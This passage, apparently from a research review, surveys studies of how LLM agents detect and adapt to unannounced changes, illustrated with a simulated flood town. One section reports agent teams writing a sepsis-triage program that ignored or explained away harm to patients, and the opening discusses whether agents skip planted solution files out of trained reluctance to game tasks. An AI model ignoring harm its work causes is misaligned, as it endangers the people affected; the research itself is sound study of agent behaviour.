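A model trained not to game its tasks might deliberately ignore a solution it finds. Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 read what agents wrote in the three turns after each sighting of a solution they did not use. It found no case in which an agent suspected a trap, and the share that stated a preference for their own approach was at most 4.9%. In half of these attempts on Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b never mentioned the solution, and in another 45% it mentioned the solution but did not follow it up. On SWE-Bench, it never mentioned the solution in 97% of these attempts.

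The judge had no separate category for agents that thought using the solution would be cheating. Explicit refusals would probably have gone into one of the two categories for deliberate rejection, so they were probably rare. But a model's written reasoning may not include everything that affects its choice. Training against shortcuts could make a model less likely to open an answer file without making it write anything about cheating.

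Renaming the file is a better test of that possibility. When the file was called "README.md", which doesn't suggest an answer key, gpt-oss-120b used it in 37.5% of attempts, almost exactly the rate for "solution.sh". If the word "solution" had been putting agents off, the rate should have risen.

Use of the file rose from 37% to 53% when a message at the moment of discovery prompted the agent to consider whether anything it had observed was relevant, and to 95% when the task included an instruction to find and run the file. The 95% result shows that the agent was able to use the file, but it can't distinguish inattention from reluctance because the instruction also gave permission. Overall, the evidence points mainly to inattention.

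Ignoring a solution is also less serious than ignoring a flood, because an agent that can do the job unaided loses little by ignoring the file, and some employers would prefer that it did so. In a stricter test, the agent would fail unless it responded to the change.

### When the usual method stops working

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, built such a test with a system called AGNI. The system starts from a terminal task that GPT-5.5 has solved and looks for a condition the solution relied on, such as permission to write in a certain folder. It then removes that condition, perhaps by making the folder read-only, without changing the instructions or the scoring. AGNI keeps the changed task only if the old solution fails, an adapted one works, and GPT-5.5 can still solve it in at least one of several attempts. Failures therefore can't be due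 to impossible tasks, although the selection may favour GPT-5.5.

Seven models attempted 140 pairs of tasks from a collection called Endless Terminals, five times each.

| Model | Original tasks solved | Changed tasks solved | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 |
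| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 |

The average gap was 30.7 points on these tasks, and 26.0 and 16.5 points on two other sets. Models that did better on the original tasks did not always adapt better. For example, GPT-5.4-mini solved more of the original tasks than DeepSeek-V4-Flash but far fewer of the changed ones.

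To find the step at which agents failed, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each turn of the changed tasks. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something was wrong about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of attempts. GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5% of attempts and revised its approach in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. Grok-4.20 therefore fell behind mainly in working out what had changed. The weaker models also more often retried the approach that had just failed, as in the loops described earlier.

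With the planted solutions, agents failed one step earlier, because they seldom mentioned the solutions at all. The two cases probably differ because a read-only folder produces an error message and blocks the work, whereas an unopened file blocks nothing. A flood warning on a noticeboard is more like the unopened file, since it doesn't interrupt any work until the flood arrives.

More reasoning helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini solved 41.5% of the changed tasks at low reasoning effort and 61.9% at high effort. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and slightly worse at high.

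Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on changed environments helps. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, by rewarding it for completing tasks, and used the same number of tasks in each condition.

| Training | Original tasks solved | Changed tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| Original tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| Half original tasks, half changed versions of other tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% |
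| Each task in both its original and its changed version | 59.8% | 29.5% |
| Both versions, with the agent naming the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% |

In the last condition, the agent had to label every action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Extra rewards for good sequences of these labels added little, and one such reward cut performance on changed tasks to 25.1%.

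Ordinary training thus made the model much better at familiar tasks but barely better at changed ones. Training on novelty more than doubled its success on changed tasks without reducing its success on the original ones. The same system generated the changes for training and testing, so the model may partly have learned what kinds of change to expect. On TB-Lite, a different set of tasks, the share of changed tasks solved rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%. Engländer and colleagues tried three kinds of training on example attempts, including one in which files vanished and reappeared, but none made agents use planted solutions more often.

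### Rules that drift without warning

A changed folder produces an error, but in *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) the only sign of change is that the agent's choices start to earn lower rewards. The agent repeatedly chooses among four actions, from the mildest intervention to the strongest, and a hidden rule determines the reward for each. Suppose the right response to a flood risk depends on rainfall, soil moisture and the level of an upstream dam. Partway through, the tide replaces soil moisture in the rule, and a high dam level starts to call for weaker action instead of stronger. Every change in the benchmark includes both a replacement and a reversal like these.

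The agent can *probe* the rule by inventing a case and seeing the payoff each action would give. Between probes, it faces batches of real cases. After each batch, the harness shows the payoffs but deletes the cases and the agent's choices, so the agent has to probe again to find out what has changed. The score is 0 for random choices and 100 for perfect ones. *Change recognition* measures how well the changes the agent reports match the real ones, penalising both omissions and false reports.

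| Model | Score | Change recognition | Earlier probes repeated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 63.7% | 10.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 47.6% | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 44.5% | 16.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 25.9% | 5.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6 | 10.3% | 0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 13.8% | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 6.3% | 0.2 |

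The list includes some of the newest models in any of these studies, such as GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. These two usually learned a good deal about the rule and often worked out part of the change, but neither came close to a perfect score.

The six models that had learned something before the change scored an average of 26.9 points lower in the first batch after it. That fall is weak evidence of how responsive they are, since no agent can react to a change before there is any sign of it. Their incomplete recovery is better evidence, because all six were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level in the last two batches. In 36.3% of the episodes that could be compared, the agent described exactly the same rule before and after the change. For GPT-6 Luna, the share was 65.6%.

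Agents were less likely to notice that a known factor had reversed than that a new one had appeared. They identified the replacement in full but missed the reversal in 17.7% of episodes, and did the opposite in only 4.1%. In the flood example, an agent might notice that the tide now matters while still treating a full dam as a danger.

Wang and colleagues varied the set-up to find the cause. Keeping the rule fixed raised the average score by 6.2 points, and leaving the completed cases in the context raised it by 9.4. Forcing agents to probe more increased the average number of probes from 34 to 54 but lowered the score by 2.0 points. The agents were probably choosing uninformative cases, though the researchers did not measure the quality of the probes directly. Qwen3.8-27B did worse when the completed cases stayed in the context, possibly because it relied on evidence that the change had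 made obsolete.

A useful probe gives different results depending on what has changed. To check whether a full dam still calls for stronger action, the agent should repeat an earlier case and then vary only the dam level. Most models that repeated more of their earlier probes in an episode tended to identify more of the change. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, a position paper by Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), argues that current agents generally lack this habit. It argues that they try varied actions but don't maintain a prediction of how the environment will respond and choose the action that would most improve that prediction. The paper leaves open whether a model could do something equivalent within its context, without a dedicated component.

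Agents may also stop checking their surroundings too early. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, had models collect keys on a small grid where conditions such as the reliability of movement could shift every 25 steps. The agents could use energy to see further or to reveal hidden squares. They mostly did this in the first few steps and then did little except move, even though the shifts came later and the agent's log recorded them. Four leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, won between 22% and 50% of games, depending on the size of the grid. The game also had false readings and spreading hazards, so the shifts can't account for all the losses.

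### Card sorting and reversal learning

Psychologists have long used simple games to study how people respond to unannounced change. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the player matches each new card to one of four others by colour, shape or number, and learns only whether the match was right. After a run of correct matches, the rule changes. A player who keeps using the old rule makes a *perseverative error*.

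Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave a 64-round version to 120 people and five models. The rule changed after eight correct matches in a row, and the instructions warned that it could change. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all made more correct matches than people did, and DeepSeek-R1 made about as many. But the first four models made most of their errors by persisting with an old rule, while people and DeepSeek-R1 made most of theirs in other ways.

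A perfect player would show the same pattern, so it need not be a sign of stubbornness. Assume that each card matches on only one attribute at a time. When the rule changes, the player's next match follows the old rule and is wrong, which counts as one perseverative error. The player then tries one of the two other attributes and is wrong half the time. Each change therefore causes one perseverative error and, on average, half an error of another kind. With about six changes in 64 rounds, and an average of one error while finding the first rule, perfect play produces about six perseverative errors and four others.

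A player can therefore have a high share of perseverative errors simply because it makes few careless ones. To show that a player persists too long, researchers would have to count the errors it makes by following the old rule after the first "incorrect". When Li and colleagues fitted a model of learning to the choices, the four high-scoring language models appeared to adjust more strongly than people to both positive and negative feedback.

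In *reversal learning*, a player chooses repeatedly between two options, one of which pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap halfway through. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) used this task to test Centaur, the model trained on data from many human experiments. Centaur predicted a player's next choice well when given a record of that player's choices so far. When it played the game itself, it switched only weakly after the swap, and in some runs it never switched. An ordinary Llama model of the same size was worse at prediction but switched more convincingly.

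Namazova and colleagues explain how a model can predict choices well and still fail to adapt. Suppose a player picks one option for the first 55 rounds and the other for the remaining 45. A program that always predicts a repeat of the previous choice correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. If the same program plays on its own, it picks one option forever. A simulated resident could likewise predict almost everything a real baker does from day to day and still stay at the oven during a flood.

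In the reversal game, Namazova and colleagues compared Centaur with a simple learning formula rather than with people. They did have human data for card sorting, where Centaur persisted with old rules substantially more than people did. It also abandoned correct rules more often, so it was less accurate overall as well as slower to change.

### Reacting too much

Some agents have the opposite problem. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025), GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people made 100 choices between two options and saw after every round what each option had given. In one task, the safe option always gave 0 points. The risky one gave 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1 points.

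After a 10-point loss, the models mostly avoided the risky option in the next round. One round later, they chose almost as if the loss had never happened, even when each prompt listed the full history. In people, the loss affected choices least three rounds after it happened, and then its influence grew again. Across four tasks, a rule that picks whichever option had the best outcome in the last round matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices, depending on the model and the form of the prompt, and 67% of people's.

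An agent like this responds to change very quickly, but it responds to noise just as quickly and soon discards new information. It might leave town on the day of the warning and reopen the shop the next morning while the river is still rising. A researcher who looked only at round 6 would call it responsive.

An agent's stated beliefs can be steadier than its choices. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026), GPT-4.1 played a slot machine for up to 50 rounds, and its ratings of the risk showed almost no trend over time (a rank correlation of 0.03 for the persona that played longest). Dubedy calls this belief rigidity, though two of the three machines had fixed odds, so a steady estimate may have been correct for those.

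Overreaction can also disrupt a whole group. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) uses a game in which players who can't communicate each submit a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, everyone receives the same feedback, such as "too low by 30". If three players each add 30 instead of 10, the total rises by 90 and overshoots the target by 60.

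If the total is off by E and the group changes it by sE, the new error is (1 + s)E, so the ideal s is −1. The average s was −0.767 for human groups in an earlier experiment and −1.386 for groups of agents. Starting from an error of 100, a group at the human average would have errors of 23, 5 and 1 in the next three rounds. A group at the agents' average would have errors of −39, 15, −6 and 2, overshooting each time but still getting closer. Overshooting makes the errors grow only if s is below −2, so the average overshoot can't by itself explain why some groups failed. Llama 3.3 agents with a plain prompt used all 15 permitted rounds in every game with exact feedback and more than three players.

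Part of the explanation may be that too many agents move at once. In human groups of 10 to 17, about 19% of players kept the same number throughout a game with exact feedback, which left fewer people for the others to coordinate with, but no agent did this. People also improved by about 0.6 to 0.9 rounds from one game to the next, while most models barely improved.

Precise information helped people more than it helped agents. Human groups of two or three needed 4.3 rounds when the feedback gave the size of the error and 9.3 when it gave only the direction. The models needed 5.0 to 11.3 rounds with the size and 6.7 to 9.0 without it. With direction alone, they did at least as well as people. The agents noticed every piece of feedback and usually moved the right way, but they failed at revising the plan because they didn't allow for everyone else correcting the same error. Maini and colleagues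 got a small Qwen model to change its number less often by rewarding it for staying put. The other models they tested date from 2024 and 2025.

### Being told and having to find out

Researchers who simulate public opinion usually put the news directly in the prompt, and their agents do respond to it. In *Modeling U.S. Attitudes Toward China via an Event-Steered Multi-Agent Simulator*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) simulated 2021 to 2025 in quarterly rounds with 100 GPT-4o mini agents. In each round, every agent read about the quarter's major events, chose 24 news articles, discussed them with other agents and rated its attitude to China from −10 to 10. Among the agents whose histories the paper traces, restrictions on chip exports lowered the ratings and a meeting between the US and Chinese leaders raised them.

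The average rating differed from a real-world index by 0.58 points, compared with 1.50 without the events and the articles. Groups that started anywhere from −7.6 to 7 followed a similar course, which suggests that the news influenced the agents more than their starting attitudes did.

The simulation is weaker evidence that the agents responded as Americans would. The index comes from Tsinghua University in Beijing and tracks relations between the two countries, which may not move with American public opinion. The model's training data may also have included some of the events. When Zhu and colleagues increased the number of agents to 200 and kept all the news, the difference rose to 1.50, as large as for 100 agents with no news.

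AGNI gives a cleaner measure of what being told is worth. Singh and colleagues repeated the changed tasks with a statement of the change in the instructions but no advice on how to handle it. The share of the lost performance that this restores is

recovery = (told − not told) / (original − not told)

If an agent solves 90% of the original tasks, 60% of the changed ones, and 81% of the changed ones when told of the change, telling it recovers 21 of the 30 points lost, or 70%. The average recovery was 71.7%, and every model's was between 59% and 82%. Most of the loss therefore came from having to discover the change. The agents in the resource-sharing pilot also had to discover how the stock really behaved. Some of the recovery may come from saved time, because an agent that knows a folder is read-only doesn't waste turns trying to write to it. The rest of the loss occurred because agents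 sometimes fail to act well even on a change they know about, or because the changed tasks are harder.

Agents can pass over information even when it is clearly worded, as they almost always did with the very plain AppWorld help text. Where the information appears seems to matter more. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b completed 56% of tasks when the solution was in a file in its folder and 76% when Engländer and colleagues pasted the same solution into the task description. An agent acts on its instructions, but it consults a help page or a list of files to find what it was already looking for.

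If a designer writes "the river will flood the town by evening" into each agent's instructions, most of the simulated town will probably leave. The same sentence may have much less effect if it appears on a noticeboard after five rounds of prices and gossip. Anyone reporting how a simulated town responds should therefore say where the warning appeared and, ideally, test both placements.

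## Whether a uniform population is more likely to miss an event

If one resident of the flood town would probably overlook the noticeboard, it is tempting to conclude that 20 similar residents would all overlook it. How likely that is depends on whether they overlook it on the same occasions. Take ten agents that each notice a warning with probability 0.4. If they notice independently, all ten miss it with probability 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. If they are so alike that a single draw decides for all of them, they all miss it 60% of the time. If they share a draw in 30% of cases and notice independently in the rest, the probability is

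0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.6¹⁰ = 0.184

or about 18%. Ten more agents would lower this only to 18.0%, because extra agents don't help when one draw decides for everyone.

On average, four in ten agents notice the event in every case, so uniformity has not made any agent less attentive, but it has made the agents fail or succeed together. All ten notice 40% of the time when they share a draw, and about 0.01% of the time when their draws are independent.

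The harm from uniformity depends on how many agents have to notice the event. If one is enough to raise the alarm, the independent population succeeds 99.4% of the time and the uniform one succeeds 40% of the time. But if the town acts only when at least six of the ten notice, the independent population's success rate falls to 17%, while the uniform one's stays at 40%. With more attentive agents, each noticing 90% of the time, the independent population does better under both rules.

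One agent noticing an event is enough only if it tells the others and they listen. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes an emergency simulation in which agents receive scripted announcements each round and can spread the word or evacuate. Each agent's message reaches a random 70% of the population, so one agent could warn most of the population in a single round.

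The figure of 30% can't be inferred from how alike the agents were before the event. Twenty bakers with identical routines might each glance at the noticeboard at random, independently of the others, while a baker, a ferryman and a nurse running on one model might tend to miss the same warnings. The joint miss rate also depends on the form of the dependence between agents. Sharing a draw 30% of the time gives any two agents a correlation of 0.3. The same correlation could give a joint miss rate of about 14% if some warnings were easier to notice than others and the chance of noticing followed a beta distribution.

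### Whether agents check less in a team

Interaction could also lower each agent's 0.4 chance of noticing the warning. If working in a group halved that chance to 0.2, ten independent agents would all miss the warning 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), about 18 times as often as with a chance of 0.4.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine running on the same Claude model. Each single agent or team wrote a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. In each team, one agent managed the project and the other eight each wrote one part, without messaging each other directly. The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview and about 35 with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only about 1 with Sonnet 4.6 and 5 with Opus 4.1.

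Missing more cases does not prove that the agents were inattentive, because the instructions also set a target of at most $1,000 per patient. A program that caught 95% of the cases would have cost at least $1,445, so every program had to sacrifice something. The researchers therefore had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program and seen the harm, and what the agents did about any harm they saw. Agents in teams were less likely to check the whole system, and more likely to ignore a problem, explain it away or treat it as someone else's responsibility.

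Sameness can't explain this gap, because the single agent and the team used the same model. Division of labour explains it better, since an agent writing one part has little reason to run the whole program. Reviews and a group chat did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, as a flood warden would be in the flood town.

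*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) tests whether merely expecting other agents to be present has a similar effect. In 22,500 interactions with three models, the agents exchanged no messages, and each model had to choose between working out an answer and conforming. The paper reports a measurable bystander effect.

### Four combinations

Diversity and responsiveness can combine in four ways, and there is at least a partial example of each.

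| | Agents respond | Agents do not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse | Rescue drones that each choose a target | Agents posting on Moltbook |
| Uniform | Traders with accurate information | Rescue drones that must all go to one target |

### Moltbook: varied posts, little adaptation

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* covers 290,251 posts on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, up to 8 February 2026. One of its tests asks whether agents write more of what other agents approve of. It takes, for example, ten consecutive posts by one agent and finds the average embedding of the three with the highest scores ("best") and of the three with the lowest ("worst"). It then measures how the agent's next ten posts moved, where d is the distance between average embeddings:

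Net progress = [d(next, worst) − d(current, worst)] − [d(next, best) − d(current, best)]

If the next ten posts are 0.03 further from the worst and 0.05 closer to the best, net progress is 0.08. For comparison, the researchers shuffled the scores among the posts and repeated the calculation. The real and shuffled results were nearly the same, and both centred on zero.

A second test compared the posts an agent wrote before and after commenting on another agent's post. The later posts did not move towards the one it had commented on any more than towards a random post from the same day.

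Moltbook may be less varied than the socialisation study suggests, because that study removed posts that appeared more than 1,000 times. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) examined the site's first three and a half days and found that 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates and that seven templates accounted for 16.1% of all messages. Pairs of non-duplicate messages shared, on average, only 4% of their combined vocabulary, but short texts rarely share many words even when they make the same point.

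The lack of adaptation may come from the harness. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) explains that Moltbook's agents regularly download a checklist from the site and follow it. Until about 1 March, the checklist had no step for reading replies to an agent's own posts, and 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads. An agent that never sees the replies to its posts can't learn from them. The equivalent in the flood town would be a harness that never copied the warning into the baker's prompt.

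This explains the first test better than the second, because an agent has presumably read a post it comments on. It may have forgotten the post, though. According to the socialisation study, Moltbook's agents had memory, but Zerhoudi and colleagues say the agents had none that lasted between sessions.

Moltbook's agents responded to their instructions. Daily posts fell by 48% after a redesigned checklist included an instruction not to post just because some time had passed. Advice to upvote good posts had little effect while it was in a reference file. After it became a step in the checklist, the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. Tone and vocabulary stayed uniform through all six instruction changes the researchers studied.

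These before-and-after comparisons have no control group, and activity on the site was already fluctuating. After a new rule against promoting cryptocurrency in the main community, daily cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83%. But their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, so most of the drop reflected a general decline in posting. Moltbook is good evidence that a varied population can ignore its own members, but it doesn't show that the agents would ignore an event placed in their instructions.

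### Correlated traders

In a market, uniform agents can respond well or badly depending on what they read. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) first gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and true value, then measured how strongly the remainders correlated between models. The correlation was higher for pairs of models with better scores on general benchmarks. After they controlled for capability, whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference.

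The correlation limits how much a larger population can help, for the same reason that ten extra agents barely reduced the 18%. Ross and colleagues calculate that, however many models contribute, the variance of the average remainder can't fall below 0.010, about half of a single model's 0.021.

The link with capability is based on only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them. More capable models may also answer more consistently, which would raise their measured correlations even if their strategies were no more alike. The remainder is not necessarily error, because the scenarios also varied in recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views, and two good traders might react to these in the same way.

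Ross and colleagues then simulated markets that mixed copies of one model with traders that bought and sold at random. The true value of the asset started at 100, jumped to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. The more language-model agents a market contained, the more closely the price followed the value. In markets without random traders, the average gap between price and value was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These uniform populations were highly responsive, but their task was easy because every agent received a noisy estimate of the value in each round.

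In another experiment, every agent also read eight comments per round claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high and telling agents to trade on a lower one. When the price is 100 and the value is 120, an agent that believes the comments puts the value at 84 to 90, so it sells when it should buy. With only language-model agents in the market, the average gap rose to five to seven times the gap in a market of random traders. Depending on the model, 42% to 68% of orders moved the price towards the true value, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

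The agents had trusted a bad source, which is different from failing to notice a change. An agent that always discounts the estimate by 30% raises its own valuation from 70 to 84 when the true value rises from 100 to 120. Its valuation rises by 14 of the 20 points but is still far too low. The average gap between price and value combines both errors, and a matching run without the jumps would separate them.

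Ross and colleagues call their overall result a "capability paradox", but the market simulations don't test it directly. Each simulation used one model at a time, and none compared strongly and weakly correlated agents that had the same information. Song's cryptocurrency experiment, which varied how many documents agents shared, comes closer.

### Disagreement when conditions change

Wu and Ito (2025), in *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement*, tested whether differences between agents help a group cope with change. They used three scenarios: drones attending to disasters on a 10 × 10 grid, defenders correcting rumours in a network, and contributors funding a public good whose cost or benefit could shift. After discussing the situation, agents in one condition voted and all carried out the winning action, while those in the other each chose their own.

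In the drone scenario, up to three disasters were active at once. A disaster moved, changed in severity or appeared about every three rounds at low volatility and every round at high volatility. The drones had either nearly identical role prompts or different ones. With different prompts, for example, a medical drone put casualties first and an infrastructure drone protected power lines and roads.

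Wu and Ito measure diversity as the average deviation from the group's most common action, or from the mean when the action is a number. For drones, the deviation is the number of grid steps. If three drones go to (2, 3) and a fourth goes to (5, 4), the fourth deviates by 3 + 1 = 4 steps and the average deviation is 1.

The table gives the share of disasters that the drones covered and the average number of rounds before a drone reached a new severe disaster.

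| How drones chose | Coverage, low volatility | Coverage, moderate | Coverage, high | Coverage, overall | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on one target | 0.771 | 0.628 | 0.639 | 0.679 | 1.32 |
| Own choice, identical roles | 0.942 | 0.865 | 0.868 | 0.892 | 0.32 |
| Own choice, roles usually different | 0.928 | 0.969 | 0.958 | 0.952 | 0.22 |
| Own choice, no discussion | 0.858 | 0.839 | 0.831 | 0.843 | 0.25 |
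| At random | 0.747 | 0.746 | 0.768 | 0.754 | 0.17 |

Voting did worst, largely because it sends every drone to one cell, so the group can't deal with two disasters at once even if every drone has noticed both. Most of the improvement came from letting drones choose for themselves, which raised coverage by 0.21 even when their roles were identical. Giving them different roles added another 0.06. Different roles helped at moderate and high volatility but did slightly worse at low volatility, though that loss could be chance because there were only five runs per setting.

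Drones that moved at random had the shortest delay. They were not responding to new disasters, but they were already so scattered that one was often nearby. Diversity can therefore protect a population without making it more responsive.

The random drones' coverage is surprisingly high. If 30 drones choose among 100 cells at random, each cell has a 26% chance of being visited in a given round. Either the runs used many more drones or coverage was measured leniently. An appendix defines coverage as containing a disaster within two rounds, which would explain part of the difference.

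Average coverage was below 0.80 when the drones hardly deviated from one another. It was highest at an average deviation of about 2 to 3.5 steps and lower again beyond that. The best amount of deviation presumably depends on the number of disasters and the distance between them, so these figures won't carry over to other tasks.

The public-goods scenario is a fairer test of voting, because agents can all contribute the same amount and still reach the target. Groups that voted nevertheless did worse, funding the good in 81% of rounds at low volatility and 71% at high volatility, compared with 92% and 87% for groups whose members chose for themselves. The gap grew from 11 to 16 percentage points as volatility increased.

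Wu and Ito also ask whether random differences would do as well as different roles. In a simple model without language models, each agent i has a position x_i, and a moving target a* stands for the best action. The agent's next position is

x_i + α(μ − x_i) + γ(a* − x_i) + βε_i

where μ is the group's mean, α and γ are the strengths of the pull towards the group and the target, and βε_i is random noise. More noise usually took the agents further from the target, but Wu and Ito report a narrow range of settings in which a little noise helped. On average it can't help in this model. An agent that is 2 units from the target and moves 1 unit in a random direction ends up either 1 or 3 units away, which is still 2 on average, and an agent already at the target can only move away from it. Any apparent benefit must come from chance variation between runs. Useful disagreement needs a reason behind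 it, such as a role that makes an agent look where the others aren't looking.

### Measuring a population's response

A researcher testing whether a uniform town misses more floods needs runs that differ only in the warning. *SocioVerse2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents simulation software that can split a run at the moment of an event. Both branches share the same history and agent memories up to that point, but only one includes the event.

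*EconAI* (2026) makes a similar comparison in a simulated economy. One run included the declaration of the US Covid emergency in every agent's prompt from March 2020 onwards. In that run, unemployment rose sharply and stayed higher than in the run without the declaration through 2021. But a model trained on later text may be reproducing what happened to unemployment that year. *Shachi* (2025) avoids this problem by simulating the US tariff announcement of April 2025 with a model released before it. In the simulation, the announcement changed the ratio of buy to sell orders and the trading volume.

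Two branches will drift apart even if no event occurs. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) warns that small changes in wording can enter later contexts and alter how the whole population develops, which makes a real response hard to tell from drift. It helps to repeat each branch many times and to include a *placebo event*, a notice of the same length and prominence as the real one that gives no reason to act. The random posts in the Moltbook study serve a similar purpose.

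In the flood town, the researcher could save the simulation at the end of round 5 and continue it 30 times with the flood warning, 30 times with a notice that the town clock will be repaired by evening, and 30 times with neither. The average shares of agents taking each action in round 6 might be:

| Branches | Open shop | Visit neighbour | Leave town |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 70% | 25% | 5% |
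| Clock notice | 66% | 28% | 6% |
| Flood warning | 30% | 20% | 50% |

One way to compare two rows is the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares:

TV = ½ Σ_a |p(a) − q(a)|

For the flood warning it is ½(0.40 + 0.05 + 0.45) = 0.45, and for the clock notice it is 0.04. The runs need to be repeated because two single runs without any notice would typically differ by about 0.14 through chance alone, even if the 20 agents acted independently.

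Other distances suit other kinds of response. *IntervenSim* (Zhang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) simulates how the public reacts to official statements on social media, and compares runs with a statement removed or its timing changed. It uses both the Wasserstein distance and dynamic time warping to compare simulated with real engagement. The Wasserstein distance takes account of how far apart two outcomes are, so it would suit a measure such as hours until departure. Dynamic time warping would be a poor way to measure delay, because it stretches one series of events to match another and can therefore match a late response to an early one.

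A distance of 0.45 doesn't show how many agents reacted. Every agent's chance of leaving might have risen from 5% to 50%, or half the agents might have gone from 5% to 95% while the others ignored the warning. The researcher can tell these cases apart by comparing each agent with itself across branches. If an agent counts as reacting when its chance of leaving rises by at least 30 percentage points, all the agents reacted in the first case and half of them did in the second.

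To detect shared misses, the researcher should count how many agents leave in each of the 30 flood branches. Suppose every agent has a 50% chance of leaving, so that the average is ten. If the agents are independent, most branches will have between 6 and 14 departures, and a branch with none would occur about once in a million. If one draw decides for everyone, either all 20 leave or nobody does. In between, the variance of the count shows how correlated the agents are. The formula is the one applied earlier to Song's traders, rewritten for a count of departures:

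Variance = N p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)c]

Here p is each agent's chance of leaving, and c is again the correlation between two agents. With N = 20 and p = 0.5, independent agents give a variance of 5. A variance of 33.5 would mean c is 0.3, the value assumed at the start for ten agents that share a draw 30% of the time. Thirty branches would give only a rough estimate.

The researcher could adapt Wu and Ito's response delay to the town if the warning gives several rounds' notice. The delay would be the number of rounds until the share of agents that have left exceeds the share in the no-notice branches by 25 percentage points. If the excess is 10 points in round 6, 30 in round 7 and 60 in round 8, the delay is one round. Subtracting the no-notice share also excludes residents who would have gone upriver anyway.

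Branching, changes to an event's timing, random baselines and response delay come from published studies. The total variation distance and the variance formula are standard statistics. The way this section combines these methods is illustrative, as are the thresholds and all the town's figures.

A fair test of uniformity also has to separate agents' tendency to miss the same warnings from how attentive each agent is. Suppose a town running on five models misses fewer floods than a town running on one. This may be because agents running on one of the five models read noticeboards more carefully, and a town running entirely on that model might do even better. The researcher should therefore run a single-model town for each of the five, and compare the mixed town with the single-model towns whose agents notice the warning about as often as agents in the mixed town do.
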